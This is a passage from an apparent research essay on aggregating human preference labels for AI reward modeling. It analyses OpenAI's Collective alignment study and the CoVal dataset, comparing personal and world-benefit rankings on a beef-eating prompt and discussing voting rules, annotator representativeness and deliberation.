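The guarantees for noisy comparisons depend on β, which can be roughly checked against the repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Participants repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called the answer "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Someone who picks the better answer with probability $q$, independently each time, repeats a choice with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. The two rates imply that $q$ is about 85% for "much better" and 71% for "slightly better".

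In the Bradley–Terry model, a $q$ of 85% means that β times the utility difference is about 1.7. If "much better" means a difference of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, β is about 3.4 and the guarantee for maximal lotteries is 1.8. If it means a difference of 0.2, β is about 8.5 and the guarantee is 4.3. The β of 4.6 that Gölz and colleagues consider realistic lies between these two estimates. A better estimate would require knowing how large a utility difference people mean by "much better", which is again the problem of measuring utility.

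The theory depends on slight preferences being less consistent, as they were here. But with ten people and 75 repeats, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11, so it could be due to chance. Participants may also have remembered some earlier choices, which would make them look more consistent than they were. A larger test would cost little compared with a preference dataset, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items as a routine check.

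The assumption that each person makes one anonymous comparison fits public datasets better than it fits the data developers collect. InstructGPT's contractors must each have made many comparisons, including several on the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues note that public datasets often leave out annotators' identities, and that a few contributors may supply most of the labels. A developer that recorded who made each choice could try to do better than $D(\beta)$, the limit for one comparison per person.

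The most serious mismatch is between annotators and users. Every bound compares averages over the people whose labels the rule receives, so none of the bounds apply to anyone else. According to Lodoen and Orchard, about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and Anthropic's were largely white. Even PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues designed for breadth, includes only English speakers from an online work platform, and they are disproportionately white, Western and educated.

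Screening can make this worse. Suppose 10% of annotator applicants would want the college-application chatbot to mention the Pell Grant, but the researchers would leave it out. If a test of agreement with the researchers excludes those applicants, all the remaining labels favour leaving it out. Maximal lotteries and the Borda count would then both wrongly favour the omission, and more labels from the same pool would not help.

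Kirk and colleagues tested how recruitment affects welfare by letting randomly drawn groups choose their favourite among the 21 models and assigning that model to everyone. They measured welfare by people's own ratings of the model and by how often they would have picked it themselves. Larger and more representative groups led to higher welfare across the population, especially for minorities.

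## Human evidence on common-good questions and discussion

The theorems on public spirit assume that annotators already give some weight to everyone's welfare. A developer who wanted to rely on these theorems would have to encourage this, perhaps by asking annotators to judge on everyone's behalf or by letting them talk to each other first. OpenAI tried the first approach in 2025, asking about 1,000 people to rank the same answers once for themselves and once for the world.

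### Two rankings of the same answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public preferences with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each judged between 5 and 20 invented prompts on subjects where people's values differ, without reading the rules. Every prompt came with four answers, three expressing different opinions about how best to reply and one from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

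For each prompt, participants first flagged any answers they found unacceptable. They then ranked the four answers by their own preference, with ties allowed, and ranked them again by what would be best for the world overall. They explained both rankings in writing. The median time per prompt was about 22 minutes. OpenAI paid $60 for the first five prompts and $30 for each one after that, with a bonus for finishing them all.

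Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe the dataset from this work in *CoVal*. It contains 1,078 prompts and 18,384 pairs of rankings from 1,012 annotators, with about 17 annotators per prompt. Of the annotators, 42% were aged 25 to 34; 362 lived in the United States, 38 in India and 10 in Japan. Hitzig and colleagues say the sample is too small to support strong claims about people in general.

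In its own analysis, OpenAI compared people's personal preferences with the Model Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI used the disagreements to identify possible changes to the Spec. When staff decided which changes to adopt, they also considered wider risks, such as mass manipulation, because the study recorded preferences on single prompts "without necessarily considering broader social factors". OpenAI therefore used its own view of the common good, although it had asked the participants for theirs. This is reasonable if participants know little about such risks, but it leaves open whether the world rankings could have served the same purpose.

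### Pooling by average position

Hitzig and colleagues combine rankings by averaging each answer's position across annotators and ordering the answers by that average. This is a Borda count, because an answer's average position and average Borda points always add up to the number of answers. A reward model that could give each answer any score would produce the same order if it were fitted to every pair in the same rankings.

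Hitzig and colleagues used this crowd ranking to test a second kind of data, participants' ratings of criteria for a good answer. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants had rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. The researchers turned these ratings into a score for any answer. In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked three answers to each of up to 20 prompts from a set of 140. One was the answer the crowd had ranked first in the original study, and the other two were rewritten versions of it. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed with the crowd ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs.

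Part of this gap follows from arithmetic. If 65% of people agreed with the crowd ranking on each pair, a score that matched that ranking perfectly would still mispredict 35% of individual choices. A developer can therefore have a method that predicts a Borda ranking well and still learn little from it about how many people that ranking disappoints.

Unlike rankings, the ratings also record how much people care, but the results depend heavily on how the ratings are combined. The more detailed of two scoring methods multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so an average of 5 from 16 people counts as much as a 10 from one person. Because participants never saw each other's criteria, one person's strongest demand can count as much as a moderate wish shared by nearly everyone who judged the prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that there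 is no single correct way to combine the ratings.

### Should people stop eating beef?

One prompt in the dataset asks whether people should stop eating beef. Answer A describes environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations and leaves the decision to the reader. Answer B defends eating beef as a personal right. Answer C says people should keep eating it because it is part of their heritage. Answer D says they should stop because cows are sentient. Fourteen annotators ranked the answers. In the averages below, each tied answer is given the mean of the positions that the tied answers occupy.

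| | Best for me | Best for the world |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who rank A above B | 7 | 8 |
| Annotators who rank B above A | 6 | 3 |
| Annotators who tie A and B | 1 | 3 |
| Average position of A | 1.68 | 1.39 |
| Average position of B | 1.75 | 1.93 |
| Average position of C | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| Average position of D | 3.71 | 3.68 |

A's lead over B grows from 7–6 to 8–3, but the crowd ranking is A, B, C, D both times. The personal result is close enough that B would have come first if one annotator who put A just above B had swapped them.

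Eight of the 14 annotators gave the same ranking both times, and five changed how they ranked A against B. Four of those five moved towards A: one went from preferring B to preferring A, two went from preferring B to a tie, and one went from a tie to preferring A. The fifth went from preferring A to a tie. If moves in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would happen 37.5% of the time. A split at least as lopsided as 12 to 3 would happen only 3.5% of the time, but at the same rate of change it would take about 42 annotators to see 15 moves. A single prompt with 14 annotators illustrates how the rankings can differ but does not establish that the question has an effect.

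The annotators also disagreed about what was best for the world. In the theory, people who know everyone's average utility and rank purely by it all submit the same ballot. Here, two randomly chosen annotators with a preference between A and B would agree 56% of the time in the world rankings and 46% in the personal ones.

Their written reasons suggest that they understood the question differently. One ranked B first for the world because people's beliefs vary and B accommodates them. Another ranked B last because it dismisses the effects of eating beef on society. Nobody compared how much different people stood to gain or lose, which a judgement about average utility requires.

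### Whether the second ranking is better

A changed ranking helps only if it moves the pooled result towards an answer with higher average utility, and nobody measured the annotators' utilities. The closest proxy in the data is their rating of how important it is to answer the question well. Four annotators rated the beef question very important, and three of them personally preferred B. If "very important" counts as 2, "somewhat important" as 1 and "not important" as 0, B leads by 8 to 7 in the weighted personal preferences.

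This illustrates how easily strength of feeling could overturn a 7–6 vote, but it doesn't establish that B was the better answer. The rating is about the question rather than the gap between A and B, and weights of 3, 2 and 1 would produce a tie. With the first set of weights, A still wins the world comparison by 8 to 3, so the two questions would select different answers. We can't tell from the data which choice would serve people better.

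The choice between A and B probably mattered little in this case. Only one annotator flagged either answer as unacceptable, and that person flagged all four. Nine annotators flagged D. A developer would lose more by choosing D than by choosing the wrong one of A and B, and changing the question barely affected D's position.

Question order is another problem because everyone ranked the answers for themselves before ranking them for the common good. Having just written an explanation, an annotator might repeat the first ranking to save effort, which would hide real differences between the two. One person gave the same explanation word for word both times. But annotators may also take a second question about the same answers as a sign that the researchers expect a different reply, which would create artificial differences. Asking half the participants in the opposite order would have helped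 to separate these effects.

Some rankings would also have changed if people had ranked for themselves twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants made the same choice only 68% of the time when asked again after three days. People are presumably more consistent after a few minutes, but without a control group whose members rank for themselves both times, we can't tell how many of the changes came from the new question.

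People may also assume that others want what they want. Suppose someone trying to rank for everyone estimates each answer's average utility by giving weight $s$ to their own utility and $1-s$ to the true average. They then rank exactly as a public-spirited annotator with γ = $1-s$ would, so equal weights give γ = 0.5. A world question could therefore be useful even if people project their own views quite heavily. But this requires the rest of their estimate to be accurate, and annotators had no information about other people's utilities.

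The personal rankings do not measure self-interest alone either. In 41% of judgements, the annotator was "not at all likely" to ask a chatbot such a question, so had little to gain personally from any of the answers. On the beef prompt, several people justified their personal ranking by saying that a chatbot should let people decide for themselves, so they were already thinking about how it should treat others. If the two rankings are similar across the dataset, this could be because the world question had no effect, or because people had the public in mind from the start.

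### What the full dataset could add

Every judgement in the dataset includes both rankings, so researchers could compare them across all 1,078 prompts without recruiting more annotators. Neither OpenAI nor Hitzig and colleagues report results for the world rankings.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) uses 319 of the prompts for a different purpose, to study which options a society should permit. It includes only annotators who gave a personal ranking. It treats a flagged answer as one the annotator does not consent to, and every other answer as approved. Every prompt had at least one flagged answer, but 175 also had an answer that nobody flagged.

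If people accept everything they don't flag, a developer could often find an answer that no annotator rejects, whichever way the question is worded. Flagging was optional, though, so people may have left some answers unflagged out of indifference or haste. An acceptable answer may also be far from the best one. Dong and colleagues cannot measure the welfare lost by choosing it over the best answer, because they construct utilities from the rankings using Borda points. This method assumes that each step down a person's ranking lowers their utility by the same amount, but rankings don't show how large the steps are.

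Dong and colleagues also want a cohesive minority to be able to block options it finds especially bad, which is a reason not to rely on averages or majorities alone when deciding what is best for everyone. Under one of their rules, a group can block an answer if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer a large enough share of the other answers to it. With four answers, a group whose members all disapprove of an answer and rank it last can block it if they make up more than a quarter of the voters. On the beef prompt, six of the 14 annotators flagged D and personally ranked it strictly last, so they could block it. The world rankings also give a group of six, but not the same six people. One person who flagged D ranked it second for the world, and the person who flagged all four answers put D last only in the world ranking.

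To compare the two questions directly, one could start with how often pairs of annotators agree on each. If the world question made people almost completely public-spirited, and they knew what was good for others, pairs should almost always agree. A small increase in agreement would be harder to interpret, because it might arise from a shared stereotype of what the world needs, or because a neutral answer seems the safe choice when judging for others. Each set of answers included several that argued for a particular view, which may have made the neutral one stand out.

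The ratings of criteria could provide a rough check on welfare. Suppose a participant gives 8 to "cites evidence" and −5 to "takes a side". An answer that does both would score 3, and one that only cites evidence would score 8. Researchers could calculate these scores for every participant, then check whether the winner of the world ranking has a higher average score than the winner of the personal ranking. If it does on most prompts where the winners differ, that would be the first sign in these data that the world question improves the outcome.

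I would not put much weight on small differences, however. Someone would have to decide which criteria each answer meets, and people may use the scale differently. Participants also rated the criteria after ranking the answers, so they may have chosen ratings that justified their rankings.

### From asking to discussing

Flanigan and colleagues suggest democratic deliberation as a practical way to increase public spirit. They write that people believe deliberation has this effect, and they prove what would follow if it does. OpenAI's participants worked independently, so the study cannot test whether deliberation increases public spirit.

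OpenAI notes that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. For example, someone could approve of a chatbot writing erotica without considering children's safety. OpenAI concludes that future studies should give people more context and more time to deliberate.

Context and discussion are different treatments, however. A participant who reads a page about the risks to children might change their ranking without speaking to anyone. A trial would therefore need at least three groups, each ranking the answers twice. Between rankings, the first group would do nothing, the second would read the page, and the third would read it and then discuss the answers. Only the difference between the second and third groups would measure the effect of discussion.

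Deliberative polls have some of this structure. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in moderated groups, and then answers the questionnaire again. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how opinions changed, but not how much of the change came from the briefing material and how much from the discussion. The comparison also cannot reveal distortion unless the questionnaires record how much each person would gain from each option.

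### Agreement about the issue

Discussion could make preferences easier to pool by leading people to agree on what the options differ about, even if they still disagree on which is best. Suppose everyone accepts that a set of answers runs from most cautious to most permissive, and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked. With an odd number of voters and no ties, majority cycles then cannot occur, so there is always a Condorcet winner.

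This would improve Copeland's guarantees, which are stronger when there is a Condorcet winner, both in the metric setting and with noisy comparisons. A fitted reward model might not benefit, because it can rank another answer above the Condorcet winner.

Single-peaked preferences do not solve the problem of intensity. Any set of rankings of two options is single-peaked, including the fifty–fifty example in which one option is worth a hundred times as much as the other. Discussion in a deliberative poll could therefore bring preferences much closer to single-peaked, and a voting rule could still choose an option that serves people badly.

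The annotators' rankings for the beef prompt were already nearly all single-peaked, so discussion could do little to make them more orderly. If ties can be broken either way, 13 of the 14 personal rankings are single-peaked when the answers are arranged D, C, B, A, and 13 of the 14 world rankings are single-peaked under the arrangement D, A, B, C. The annotators' disagreement about A and B did not come from confused or cyclical preferences, and discussion could help mainly by revealing how much the choice mattered to each of them.

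### Persuasion and conformity

We would also expect more agreement after discussion if people gave in to the most insistent speaker. For example, suppose three annotators choose between $a$ and $b$. Two of them value $a$ at 0.6 and $b$ at 0.5, and the third values $a$ at 0. Before the discussion, $a$ wins by two to one. If the first two then give in to the third, all three choose $b$.

If the third annotator values $b$ at 1, the discussion raised average utility from 0.40 to 0.67, and for these particular people the ratio of the best option's average utility to the chosen option's fell from 1.67 to 1. The other two would make this switch for everyone's benefit if their γ were above about 0.27. If the third annotator values $b$ at only 0.1 but argues stubbornly, the discussion lowered average utility from 0.40 to 0.37, and the ratio rose from 1 to 1.09. The ballots are identical in both cases,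 so we cannot tell which one happened by comparing rankings before and after a discussion.

Researchers could distinguish them by asking everyone to rate the answers privately before anyone speaks. They should also collect the final rankings privately, since people may go along with a group in public without changing their minds. Asking for the ratings again after the discussion would show whether people had learned something about their own interests. If the two sets of ratings favoured different answers, the researchers would have to decide which to trust. Ratings made after the discussion are better informed, but they may also reflect the pressure to conform that the trial is meant to detect.

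Discussion also makes labels less independent, which matters for the number of annotators a trial needs. If annotators talk in groups of $k$ and the labels within a group have a correlation of $c$, then $n$ labels contain about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)c}$$

independent ones. With groups of three and a correlation of 0.5, 300 labels are worth about 150. If every group ends up unanimous, they are worth 100. A researcher who treated all 300 as independent could easily mistake the influence of a few persuasive people for a general effect of discussion.

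Neither Flanigan and colleagues nor OpenAI measured distortion before and after a discussion, and the theorems on small groups rest on assumptions about how members reach a decision, not on observations. The dataset would be a practical starting point for such a measurement because it contains prompts, answers and individual rankings. Hitzig and colleagues also brought back 685 of the original participants for a follow-up study, enough for 228 groups of three. Some participants would have to serve as controls, however, and all would first need to rate how much each answer is worth to them.
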